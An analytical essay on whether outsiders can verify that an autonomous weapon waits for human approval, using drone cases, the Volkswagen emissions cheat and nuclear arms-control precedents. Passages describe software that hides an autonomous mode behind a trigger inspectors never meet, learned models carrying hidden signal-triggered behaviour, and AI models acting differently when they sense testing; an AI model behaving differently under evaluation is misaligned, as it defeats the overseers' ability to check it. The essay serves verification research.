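The word "restored" implies that the gun used to fire automatically. The AR-15, a civilian rifle based on the military M16, has a metal stop that keeps a military selector switch from turning to automatic. Someone can file the stop away and fit military parts, but an ordinary AR-15 is not legally a machine gun, and it has no earlier automatic state to restore. A turret whose maker never wrote an AUTO mode would also fall outside a "restored" test, even if a programmer could add the mode in a day. A rule for software would have to cover modes that someone can readily add as well as modes they can readily restore.

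Hours per gun are also a poor measure for a networked fleet. If restoring one M14 takes six hours of skilled work, restoring 200 takes about 1,200. But if programmers take a week to write an autonomous build for one turret, the other 199 may need only a few minutes each, or a single command to all of them. A judge who looked at one turret would conclude that a week is fairly long, but a neighbouring state would care more that the whole fleet could change in just over a week.

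Undoing a weld also requires cutting metal, so a certificate issued in 2016 still describes the gun unless someone has done that. The turret's next software update could make its certificate wrong, even if the maker only meant to improve the tracking. An authority would have to tie each certificate to an exact software build and issue a new one after every change. Frequent updates could make that slow, and an army under attack would have good reasons to install an update before the new certificate is issued.

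The rule would also be harder to enforce on a foreign army's turret than on a rifle. When American prosecutors say that a rifle can be readily restored, a judge can order the owner to hand it over, and a government examiner can try to restore it in a workshop. No court can make a foreign army hand over its turret, and the examiner would also need the source code, the passwords and the stored copies of the software. Gun law assumes that the state is checking someone else, but a turret usually belongs to the state itself.

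## Can an outsider tell by watching, examining or testing the weapon?

Outsiders who cannot make a foreign army hand over its turret must rely on whatever access they can get. Anyone near the airfield can watch the gun, and an enemy may recover pieces of one after a battle. Very occasionally, an owner might invite inspectors to test the gun or read its code. More access gives better evidence, but showing that a weapon fired on its own is nearly always easier than showing that it cannot do so.

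### Watching the shot

When the turret shoots down a drone, someone standing at the fence sees the barrel swing, hears a burst and watches the drone fall. The camera, motors and ammunition work the same way whether or not a person in the hut pressed the button, so a shot ordered by a person can look identical to one the turret fired on its own.

Reaction time is one clue still available to an observer with good instruments. People need about a fifth of a second to respond to a simple signal they are expecting, and longer to look at a picture and decide what it shows. If the turret fires a twentieth of a second after a drone comes out from behind a hangar, nobody approved the shot after seeing the drone appear. But the operator may have approved firing at that drone a minute earlier, when radar picked it up. The observer learns even less from a slow shot, because a programmer can make the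 software wait two seconds before firing.

Radio signals are another clue, but an unreliable one. Silence may mean that nobody is giving commands, or that the commands travel by cable. Pilots in Ukraine steer some drones through fibre-optic cables, which a radio receiver cannot pick up, and the same is true of the cable between the turret and its hut. Radio traffic also doesn't show that a person approved anything. TechSpot relays a Ukrainian general's description of the MS001, a Russian drone that can decide and strike without external commands but also has real-time telemetry. An outsider who picked up its signals might wrongly conclude that someone was flying it.

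If an enemy jams the link and the weapon still hits its target, the weapon did not need the link at that moment, but a person may still have chosen the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes the Tyuvik, a light Russian attack drone that can fly without contact with its pilot under jamming. Its developers say it strikes by itself only after operators have picked the target. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that even systems running without direct human control typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely on their own.

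If the weapon stops under jamming, that is also weak evidence that it can't fire on its own. Its designers may have set it to hold fire when the link drops but also given it an AUTO mode that nobody had selected that day. A neighbouring state also can't jam an airfield's defences in peacetime without causing an incident, and jamming wouldn't affect a turret controlled by cable.

Someone who recorded hundreds of shots could look for patterns in their timing. Operators get tired, so their reaction times vary and probably get worse towards the end of a night shift. A gun that responds equally fast at noon and at four in the morning would be suspicious, as would ten guns that fire at ten different drones in the same instant when only one operator is on duty. This is probably the best evidence that observation alone can provide, but an owner who expected this analysis could add random delays.

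The public may not learn of such an attack for years. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a report of 10 June 2026, which claimed that Ukrainian drones in "Terminator mode" had killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar without human oversight. The attack was reportedly a test carried out around mid-2024. *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (Homeland Security News Wire) attributes details to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, who said that the ten drones had lost their communications link and used their own software to find and attack targets. Nobody has confirmed the claim. If it is true, the public learned of the attack about two years late, apparently from someone on the side that launched it.

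### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that a weapon attacked people on its own comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored breaches of the arms embargo on the country. In 2020, forces of Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, were pushing back the army of Khalifa Haftar. The government forces' weapons included the Turkish company STM's Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone that dives at a target and explodes.

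The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes the panel's finding that convoys and retreating soldiers were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The panel wrote that these systems had been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

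The passage does not establish that a robot killed people without orders, though much of the press read it that way. "Remotely engaged" could describe a person pressing a button from far away, and the word "or" leaves it unclear which weapon hit which convoy. A drone can also attack without a data link because its operator picked the target before the link dropped, as with the Tyuvik. The passage does not identify a particular attack or victim, or explain how the panel knew how the drones were programmed.

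Commentators noticed these gaps at the time. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) reported that it was unclear whether any soldiers had died in the attack, although the experts implied that some had. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) noted that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone while operating without supervision. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), said that the age of autonomous warfare had arrived, "or so it would seem", and that the "thorny definitional questions" remained open.

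STM denied the claim. According to EurAsian Times, its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said the drone depends on "a manual operator pressing a button". Turkey's head of defence procurement, İsmail Demir, said the Turkish forces' procedure for giving the final order left no room for such an attack. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* added that the allegations came from people whose names the panel kept confidential.

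The panel's readers could not question its sources, and STM's customers could not be expected to show anyone their records. But the two sides largely agreed about what the drone can do. The Lieber Institute quotes a description of "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" that let the Kargu-2 operate autonomously as well as under manual control. The two sides disagreed about which mode the drone was in on a particular day in 2020, and even an intact Kargu-2 from the battlefield might not have settled that, because the same drone can work in either mode. On the public evidence, it is reasonable to believe that the Kargu-2 could attack on its own and to remain undecided about whether it did so in Libya.

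### The drone at the petrol station

Investigators had much more evidence in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front line. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station there. One failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

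On 24 August The New York Times reported that onboard software, not a pilot, had chosen the final target of a Molniya, a fixed-wing drone that Russia mass-produces. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the report and explains why Ukrainian drone experts, officers and forensic investigators believed this. The drone was flying in a group of about six.

| What investigators reported | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
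|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas | No operator could send commands during the flight | The drones were following a programmed route |
| None of the group transmitted radio signals | Nobody was watching live video from them | The same |
| The drones carried a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer | Software was analysing the camera's pictures | The computer was only recognising landmarks to stay on course |
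| Code on the computer showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to attack | The software could pick out a target such as a propane tank | The function was installed but not in use on that flight |

Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă* (roughly, "We will be living in a 'Terminator' film. It's no joke"), a Romanian account of the same investigation, says that a missing antenna would not by itself prove that a drone chose its target, because Russia could have programmed the drone to follow a route, as an aircraft's autopilot does. But according to the article, such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip.

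That reply is weaker than it seems. The investigators also found pictures of the terrain on the computer that the drone could use to stay on course, so a drone flying to fixed coordinates might have carried the chip just for navigation. Russia has also used the Jetson Orin in weapons that a person can steer. United24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* describes a downed drone with the chip that operators could possibly guide remotely. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that four families of Russian weapons use the same computer. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the Nvidia module the best evidence of Russia's experiments with autonomy, but the code seems to be stronger evidence because it concerns targets.

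Much less of this has independent confirmation. Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in the story, supplied the account of the code. They showed reporters the wreckage of two drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that each contained a Jetson Orin. But Meduza points out that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so Nvidia confirmed only the make of a computer in similar drones. Other reports, such as Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), relay the same investigation and add no confirmation of their own.

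Still, probably nobody was controlling the drone when it hit the wall. It had a camera and a program for recognising propane tanks but no means of sending pictures to a pilot, a combination that is hard to explain any other way. The finding also fits several months of reported Russian tests in the same city.

It is harder to say who chose the target. Operators had sent the drone to that particular petrol station, and it then looked for something there to hit, probably the propane tanks. A Russian officer could say that a person had selected the target, meaning the station, while the investigators say that the software did, meaning the tank. Even perfect wreckage would not settle that disagreement. (Vadim Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, called the drone a preprogrammed instrument trained in virtual reality to follow certain objects, which leaves room for both descriptions.)

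### What hardware can and cannot show

Suppose the neighbouring state captures the airfield turret intact and finds no cable, antenna or button. It can conclude that the gun had to act alone, because an operator in the hut would have needed some physical route to the weapon to approve a shot.

If it instead finds a cable, a console and a well-worn button, a person could have approved every shot. But the turret could also have fired alone whenever its owner wanted, because supervised and full autonomy use the same equipment. The camera and the fire-control computer don't distinguish the two either, since the turret needs both to track and aim for an operator. Inspecting the hardware can therefore show that a weapon had to act alone, but it can rarely rule out that a weapon was able to.

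The main exception is a firing circuit that only the operator's button can close. An inspector can trace its wires and show that the computer has no way to fire the gun. But the inspector would have to trace every wire, since a small hidden relay could close the circuit without the button. The result would also apply only to the turret inspected, and the owner's other 199 might be wired differently.

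Learning from wreckage also depends on luck. Investigators could read the computers on some of the Russian drones because the drones failed to explode and the computers were not encrypted. Encryption is common and cheap, so Russia could easily protect the next batch. And wreckage usually becomes available only after an attack, too late for a neighbour who wants to know in peacetime whether an assurance is true.

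### Testing the gun

An owner who wants outsiders to believe the assurance might invite them to a firing range. The inspectors fly drones at the turret while the operator leaves the button alone, and they count how often the gun fires. A single shot would disprove the assurance, but if the gun never fires, the inspectors still need to know how much that proves.

Let *p* be the chance that the turret fires without approval in any one trial. The chance that it does not fire is then 1 − *p*, and if the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The inspectors look for the largest *p* that would still produce such a clean run 5 per cent of the time:

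(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *n* × *p* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials without an unwanted shot, the inspectors can say with 95 per cent confidence that the turret's rate of unwanted shots is no higher than about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, the inspectors would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no unwanted shots in *n* trials.

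| Clean trials | Upper bound on unwanted shots | Time needed at 100 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | under a day |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 3 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 300 days |

Three hundred clean trials cannot rule out an unwanted shot in 1 per cent of encounters. An army with 200 turrets that each meet 50 drones a year has 10,000 encounters a year, so its turrets could fire without approval 100 times a year and still be consistent with the test. To lower that limit to one shot a year, the inspectors would need 30,000 clean trials, which would take most of a year of daily testing.

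The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Software usually does the same thing when it gets the same input, so flying the same drone along the same path 300 times on a clear afternoon is little more than one trial. The inspectors would need to vary the drones, weather, light, direction and number of targets. The result covers only the software they tested, so it would mean less for a weapon that keeps learning after it enters service, a problem Homeland Security News Wire also raises.

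### A condition the test never meets

The rule of three fails if autonomous fire depends on something that never happens during the test. Suppose the turret waits for approval while its cable to the hut works, but fires on its own ten seconds after the cable fails. The inspectors run 30,000 trials with a working cable, and the gun never fires. They announce an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the chance that it fires on its own, even though it will do so whenever the cable is down for ten seconds.

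In service, the cable is down during one encounter in every thousand. The true rate depends on how the turret behaves in both situations:

Unwanted shots per encounter = (share with cable working × rate when it works) + (share with cable down × rate when it is down)

The turret never fires without approval while the cable is working, but always does when the cable is down. The true rate of unapproved firing is therefore 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the announced bound. The inspectors' arithmetic is correct, but they tested the turret only with the cable working. More trials under that condition would make them more confident without testing what happens when the cable is down.

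If the inspectors guess the condition, they need only one trial. They unplug the cable and wait. If they do not guess it but their trials include cable failures as often as real life does, they need about 3,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. (This is the rule of three again, applied to the failure and not to the shot.)

An owner who wanted to cheat could program the weapon to leave approval mode only under a condition that no inspector would meet by chance. The software might wait until after a certain date, until the weapon is outside certain map coordinates, or until it receives a secret 20-digit code. Trying every such code at a billion a second would take more than 3,000 years.

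### How Volkswagen passed its tests

Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars. Its cars passed American regulators' laboratory exhaust tests, in which the car's driven wheels turn on rollers while the driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, West Virginia University, 2014) reports measurements from three diesel cars driven on ordinary roads with portable equipment on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

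In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency said that Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests from the car's speed, the air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns in a laboratory. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road. About 482,000 cars in the United States had this software, and Volkswagen said that about 11 million worldwide were affected.

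No number of extra laboratory tests would have revealed this. The university's researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the cars outside the laboratory, which was possible because anyone can rent a Volkswagen and drive it. Weapons inspectors cannot do the same with a turret, because its ordinary use is in war, which they cannot reproduce and would not be invited to watch.

Even after the road measurements, Volkswagen told regulators for more than a year that technical problems and unusual driving conditions explained the results, and it recalled cars for a software fix that helped only a little. It admitted the truth after regulators threatened to withhold approval for the next year's models. An inspector who saw a foreign turret fire unexpectedly would probably hear about a technical fault too, and could not make a similar threat.

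### Reading the code

Inspectors who can read the turret's software can look for the instruction that depends on the hidden condition, instead of waiting for the condition to occur. In principle this is a big improvement, but some people take a mathematical result called Rice's theorem to mean that such a search cannot work.

Henry Gordon Rice proved in a theorem published in 1953 that no general method can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a certain way, unless all programs behave that way or none does. The theorem covers behaviour such as never firing without approval.

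No general method can determine whether any given turret's software will make it fire without approval. Turret software could first run any other computer program to the end and then fire without approval. That turret would fire on its own only if the other program finished. A checker that worked for every turret could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

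However, the theorem is about all possible programs, and an inspector needs an answer about only one. Engineers can make the part that controls firing easy to check by giving it a fixed amount of memory and no loops that might run forever. Suppose this part has two inputs, "ready" and "approved", each either on or off. An inspector can go through all four combinations in a minute and confirm that only one fires the gun. A controller with several modes has more combinations, but a computer can check millions of them.

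A checking program may also be allowed to return an inconclusive result. It approves software only when it can prove that the gun waits for a person, and inspectors reject everything else. They will reject some harmless programs, but a sound checker will never approve a dangerous one. This gives the owner a reason to write software that the checker can verify.

In *How They Did It*, Contag and colleagues (2017) used this kind of analysis on car engine software. They wrote tools that searched the code for the part that recognised an emissions test, without driving any of the cars. They found a possible cheating function in more than 400 of about 900 versions of the software. But they knew what to look for, because it was already public that Volkswagen had cheated and roughly how. Before that, Volkswagen's cheating function had gone unnoticed for years.

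Code inspection also has limits unrelated to Rice's theorem. A proof about the firing controller gives no assurance that the weapon won't fire on its own if another program can also send the firing signal. The code that inspectors read may differ from the software on the turret, a mismatch that technical means such as remote attestation are meant to detect. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) showed another risk. A compiler, the tool that turns readable code into instructions for the machine, can be altered to add a function that appears nowhere in the code programmers wrote. Inspectors would have to check the compiler as well.

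Learned models are much harder to inspect than ordinary code. Whoever trains such a model can hide a behaviour that appears only on a chosen signal, and an inspector may fail to find it even with the entire file. Some AI models have behaved differently when their input suggested they were being tested. An owner who wants to make inspection possible should therefore keep the rule that firing requires approval in ordinary code, or preferably in the wiring, even if a learned model does the tracking.

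### Can anyone verify autonomy?

Researchers who have studied this problem mostly agree that looking at a weapon once from the outside is not enough, but they disagree about what to do instead.

Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wrote *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* for a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons. They accept that a remotely operated weapon and an autonomous one may differ only in software, which an army could change soon after an inspection. They therefore propose checking what happened in each attack, using tamper-resistant records of the operator's decision. This would avoid the hardest question, whether a weapon could ever fire alone. But a state could keep perfect records for years while also keeping an AUTO mode ready to use.

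Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, are more doubtful about looking inside weapons. Inspectors would need intrusive access to the software, states would fear revealing secrets and weaknesses, and a later update could invalidate the result. They suggest that states might have more success limiting what outsiders can see, such as a weapon's physical characteristics or behaviour. A limit on the number of small armed drones, for example, would work whatever software the drones had. But such a limit would not show whether a permitted turret waits for approval, and a rule about behaviour would be hard to check because a shot fired with approval can look the same as one fired without it.

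Mittelsteadt (2021) is the most optimistic of them. In *AI Verification*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, he reduces the question to whether a system contains AI and, if so, which functions that AI could control. Inspectors could then concentrate on the parts that connect the software to the regulated function, and protect those parts against later tampering. On the turret, they would examine the path from the fire-control computer to the trigger, but not the radar or the targeting model. An army might tolerate that, since the firing circuit is probably the least secret part of the gun. It would still have to let the inspectors in, and they would have to be sure that they had found every path to the trigger.

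Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check against an objective standard, whereas AI has no equivalent that can detect harmful behaviour before it happens. They consider methods for working out what goes on inside a learned model still too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept, and they want AI researchers to take a leading role in developing better ones.

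This concern covers military AI in general, including language models that advise commanders, and it applies fully to a weapon that has learned when to shoot. It applies less to a turret whose computer cannot close the firing circuit. An inspector with a wiring diagram and a meter can check for the gap in that circuit, much as a nuclear inspector measures radiation, and another inspector can repeat the measurement. This check doesn't work for weapons that take their orders by radio, because they have no such gap.

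## How have treaties dealt with capabilities that were present but switched off?

Nuclear negotiators were working on this problem long before anyone discussed autonomous weapons. Since the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have agreed to limit their long-range missiles and bombers, but each wanted to keep some of them for other uses. So they had to decide when a bomber that could once carry nuclear weapons stopped counting as a nuclear bomber, and how the other country could tell.

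### Missiles aimed at the sea

On 14 January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced that by 30 May their strategic nuclear missiles would no longer have targets. In their declaration, printed in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994), they described the pledge as the end of nearly half a century in which the two countries had run their nuclear forces, day to day, as adversaries.

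The two countries changed only their missiles' target data and removed no missiles or warheads. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear forces, three of the four American missile types then held no target data. The guidance computer of the older Minuteman III needed a constant reference, so the United States pointed that missile at the open ocean. Either country could restore targets in seconds to minutes.

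Neither country let outsiders check. The Moscow Times reported that observers could not confirm the new targeting, and that Russian military leaders were not at all concerned about it because their forces remained ready. Their lack of concern suggests that they had given up very little. The newspaper also said that the Minuteman III would take a while to retarget, so outsiders disagreed about how quickly the change could be reversed. Even an inspector with full access would have learned little more, since a crew could have changed the data back soon after the inspection.

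A Russian diplomat had argued that switching off computer programs at launch sites would be simpler and less costly than scrapping missiles, according to another report in The Moscow Times. Russian analysts doubted at the time that anyone could verify that the programs were off.

The pledge probably made the world a little safer. If a Minuteman III had launched by accident, it should have come down in the sea rather than on a Russian city. The Moscow Times made this point about Russia's missiles because it feared that the government might lose control of a weapon during the country's political crisis. The pledge offered almost no protection against a deliberate attack. Similarly, an order not to select AUTO on the airfield turret reduces the risk of an accident but does almost nothing to prevent deliberate use.

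In 1997 Yeltsin extended the pledge to the rest of NATO, and the first English translation said he had promised that the missiles would "have their warheads removed". The Jamestown Foundation reported that officials in Moscow corrected this, saying Russia would only erase the targeting programs and replace them with "zero flight missions". Removing the warheads from a missile force is slow, heavy work that leaves something to inspect, so the first translation briefly made the pledge seem far stronger than it was.

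### Differences that a satellite could see

The SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, dealt with a similar problem in bombers. Neither country allowed the other's inspectors onto its air bases, so each had to rely mainly on satellites, which could not detect an order forbidding a bomber's crew to carry nuclear weapons.

The negotiators began by counting every aircraft of a listed bomber type as a heavy bomber. A country could exempt an aircraft only if it had "functionally related observable differences" indicating that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. (The wording is in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT II*, a copy of the treaty's text.)

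A difference that shows a weapon lacks a capability must be both observable and functionally related to that capability. For example, a tanker built on a bomber's airframe might have no bomb bay doors. A satellite can see that the doors are missing, and an aircraft without them cannot drop bombs from inside its body. A red stripe on the tail would be just as easy to see, but someone could paint one on a working bomber. On the turret, a green lamp that shows "approval mode" is like the stripe. A missing firing actuator is like the missing doors, because the turret needs that part to fire by itself.

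The rule also left it to the owner to show a relevant difference. If an outsider could see none, the aircraft counted under the treaty, whatever the air force said about its plans.

### The B-1B bomber

Later treaties allowed inspections. Under START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, a country eliminating a mobile missile had to cut the missile's launch canister into two or three pieces. Inspectors then confirmed what they had seen in a written report, according to the treaty text kept by the Federation of American Scientists. The United States converted some of its bombers instead of cutting them up, because they were still useful.

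The B-1B, a fast long-range bomber, lost its nuclear mission in 1994, and the Air Force spent nothing more on keeping it ready for one. That decision did not change its treaty status, and it still counted as a nuclear bomber until 2007, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *B-1B Lancer*.

Between November 2007 and March 2011, Air Force mechanics welded a metal sleeve into one of the B-1 bomber's attachment points for each pylon, the arm that carries a missile under the aircraft, so that pylons for nuclear cruise missiles no longer fit. They also removed two cable connectors from each weapons bay, which blocked the signal that prepares a nuclear weapon for use. Pawlyk (2017) reports in *START Lanced the B-1's Nukes* that the Air Force also destroyed the pylons.

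Ten Russian officials then came every year, alternating between the two B-1B bases, to "confirm that we haven't unconverted them", as an American arms control analyst told Pawlyk. The two countries took small details seriously. In 2004 American diplomats had brought a statement to the treaty's commission to settle a question about replacing the covers on the pylon joints. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Attachments to U.S. Opening Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXVI (Part 1)* (2004) reproduces the statement.

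The conversion could be reversed. "Anything is possible with money and time," the same analyst said. Richard Aboulafia, an aviation consultant, thought making the B-1B nuclear again would cost relatively little, but enabling it to get through modern air defences would cost $2–3 billion or more. The weld was therefore probably not the only reason for Russia's confidence. The United States had little reason to want a nuclear B-1B, and because it had converted all of them, finding even one with nuclear equipment would have proved cheating.

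The Air Force is now reopening part of what it closed on the B-1. In its 2026 budget it asked for just over $50 million for new pylons, according to TWZ's *B-1B To Finally Get New External Pylons Drastically Expanding Missile Carriage Potential*. Boeing's *New B-1 carriage design opens the door to more missions* (2026) reports that engineers have finished a preliminary design review. The pylons use the six mounting points originally meant for nuclear cruise missiles but will carry conventional weapons, perhaps including hypersonic ones.

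An ordinary upgrade can weaken an assurance even if nobody wants the old function back. Adding missile pylons to the B-1B removes a simple visual check. Until now, a pylon under a B-1B in service would have looked suspicious, but soon it will be normal. The upgrade does not make the B-1B a nuclear bomber, because the connectors in its weapons bays are still missing.

### The B-52H and the Trident tubes

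New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, and to 800 launchers and bombers in total each. Each country could make up to 18 inspections a year, and inspectors could check the unique number on every missile and bomber against a list. A bomber or launch tube no longer counted toward the limits once its owner had made it incapable of using nuclear weapons.

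The United States used that rule for some of its B-52H bombers, a type that still has a nuclear mission. It also disabled four missile tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, 56 in total. In February 2018 the Russian Foreign Ministry said it could not confirm the conversion of 56 Trident launchers and 41 B-52Hs, according to TASS, a Russian state news agency. The bomber figure is higher than the 30 conventional-only B-52Hs in the Air Force's current fleet of 76, probably because Russia also counted aircraft in storage.

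Russia described the changes to the bombers in a letter to American lawmakers that December, quoted in TWZ's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt* (2019). Inside the aircraft, mechanics had removed a switch for the nuclear use codes and the box that connected it, fitted a plate where the switch had been, taken out cable connectors and capped the loose wires. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the general in charge of the bombers had promised before the work began that a box on the outside would show which ones had been changed.

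The navy removed some components from four tubes on each submarine and sealed each tube with a steel plate. *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty* (Kristensen, 2018) uses official data to show that the navy disabled the last 20 tubes, five submarines' worth, within six months in 2017. At that pace, restoring the tubes on all 14 submarines would take about 17 months, though the navy could presumably work faster in an emergency.

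Russian inspectors had seen a converted B-52H by the end of 2015, and they also saw the sealed tubes on one submarine, the USS *West Virginia*. Russia objected that it could not verify the other 40 bombers and that the United States could quickly put the parts back. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that up to 2,000 warheads could return to the converted bombers and submarines, according to Interfax.

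The United States replied that New START did not require irreversible changes, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* supports that reading. Russia could use its inspections to check that the changes were still in place. The United States also offered a closer look at the steel plates and a cabinet-level written declaration that it did not intend to convert the bombers back. Russia called the offers "a step in the right direction" but asked for more.

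The two governments were mostly arguing about different claims. The United States maintained that the function was off and that Russia could inspect it, while Russia wanted to know how long it would take to turn back on. The United States had the better case on the treaty's wording, but Russia was right that the conversions were reversible. Russia also had other reasons to complain. TWZ noted that the letter used these disputes to play down American concerns about Russia's own weapons.

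A third complaint concerned four American silos for training missile crews. The United States had counted them under START but stopped under New START because they were "not intended or used" to launch a missile, according to an official American analysis of the treaty that the International Panel on Fissile Materials has published. So the two countries also disagreed about whether a capability was switched off or had never existed, as people do about Rafael's sentry gun.

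The United States and Russia reached an understanding on extra voluntary measures for the submarines' launch tubes, according to the U.S. State Department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023). The department described no similar understanding for the B-52Hs. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary in charge, said that the submarine measure needed only a Russian inspection, as quoted in Leone's *Russia officially suspends New START treaty, State spox says* (2023). But the two countries had stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to restart them. It suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and its inspectors never came to check the new measure before New START expired on 5 February 2026.

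Soon afterwards, Air Force Global Strike Command said it could make its entire B-52 fleet nuclear-capable again if the president ordered it. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports a former B-52 pilot's view that the wiring is probably still in place and that mechanics could refit the missing parts without much difficulty. A member of Congress expected the work to be expensive, and it is unclear how long it would take. This confirms that the conversion depended on a continuing decision not to reverse it, though it doesn't suggest that the United States broke the treaty while it was in force.

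On paper, the two bombers were converted in similar ways, since both lost the connectors that a nuclear weapon needs. Yet Russia's letter did not complain about the B-1B. The most important difference may have been that the Air Force kept no nuclear B-1Bs, while 46 B-52Hs still carry nuclear weapons. The Air Force therefore has the spare parts, manuals and trained mechanics to convert the other 30 B-52Hs back.

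### Launchers in Romania and Poland

Aegis Ashore, an American missile defence system with sites in Romania and Poland, is a land version of the Aegis combat system on warships. It uses a similar launcher, the Mk 41, which on ships can also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles at targets on land. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the United States and Russia from having ground-based missiles with the Tomahawk's range.

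Ryabkov called the launchers a "direct and flagrant breach" of the treaty because they would allow the United States to fire Tomahawks from the ground, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance. The United States replied in December 2017 that the sites could not fire Tomahawks because they lacked the software, fire-control hardware, support equipment and other infrastructure, according to Defense Mirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty*.

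The missing items could take very different amounts of time to restore. Existing software is quick to load, but new fire-control hardware has to be delivered, installed and tested. The United States did not say publicly how long any of this would take. Russia could see the launchers by satellite, but not what was missing from the buildings next to them.

On 18 August 2019, just over two weeks after leaving the INF Treaty, the United States fired a version of the Tomahawk from a Mk 41 launcher on land. A Pentagon spokesperson confirmed the launcher type to Janes. The test did not show that the launchers at the sites in Romania and Poland could do the same. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the United States had always said Mk 41 launchers could fire Tomahawks, except for the ones at these sites. The group also argued that a launcher broke the treaty only if it had launched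 a banned missile from the ground, which had not happened while the treaty was in force.

Even so, the test made the assurance harder to rely on. Engineers had assembled everything a land-based Mk 41 needed to fire a Tomahawk, either before the United States left the treaty or in the roughly two weeks between its withdrawal and the test. Either possibility would worry a Russian planner.

In October 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, President Putin suggested that Russia would let inspectors confirm that a disputed Russian missile was not in Kaliningrad if Russia could inspect the Aegis Ashore launchers. The inspections never took place, and Russia later ended its own moratorium on such missiles. Inspectors could probably have confirmed that the launchers lacked the hardware, but it would have been much harder to prove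 that they lacked the software.

### The reactor at Yongbyon

North Korea's disablement of its Yongbyon nuclear complex is the only one of these cases in which negotiators explicitly aimed for delay. The complex's three main parts were a plant that made fuel, a small reactor that turned some of the fuel into plutonium, and a plant that extracted the plutonium for bombs. In October 2007, having already shut down the reactor, North Korea agreed with the United States and four other countries to disable all three.

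Disabling North Korea's nuclear facilities meant altering them so that restarting them would take extra time and effort, as the Arms Control Association's *NK Shuts Down Reactor; Talks Progress* explains. According to the U.S.-Korea Institute's *SAIS U.S.-Korea Yearbook 2008* (2010), the goal was to keep them out of operation for at least a year.

The countries agreed on 11 steps, and North Korea completed eight by the end of 2007. Three of the harder ones remained: unloading about 8,000 spent fuel rods from the reactor, removing the machinery that moves its control rods, and making the unused fuel rods unusable. Yongbyon officials counted 12 actions instead. Arms Control Wonk's *Hecker on Disablement* (2008) reproduces their list, which includes the "removal and storage" of tanks, furnaces and lathes. Stored equipment can be reinstalled, as can the turret's actuator if it is kept in a drawer.

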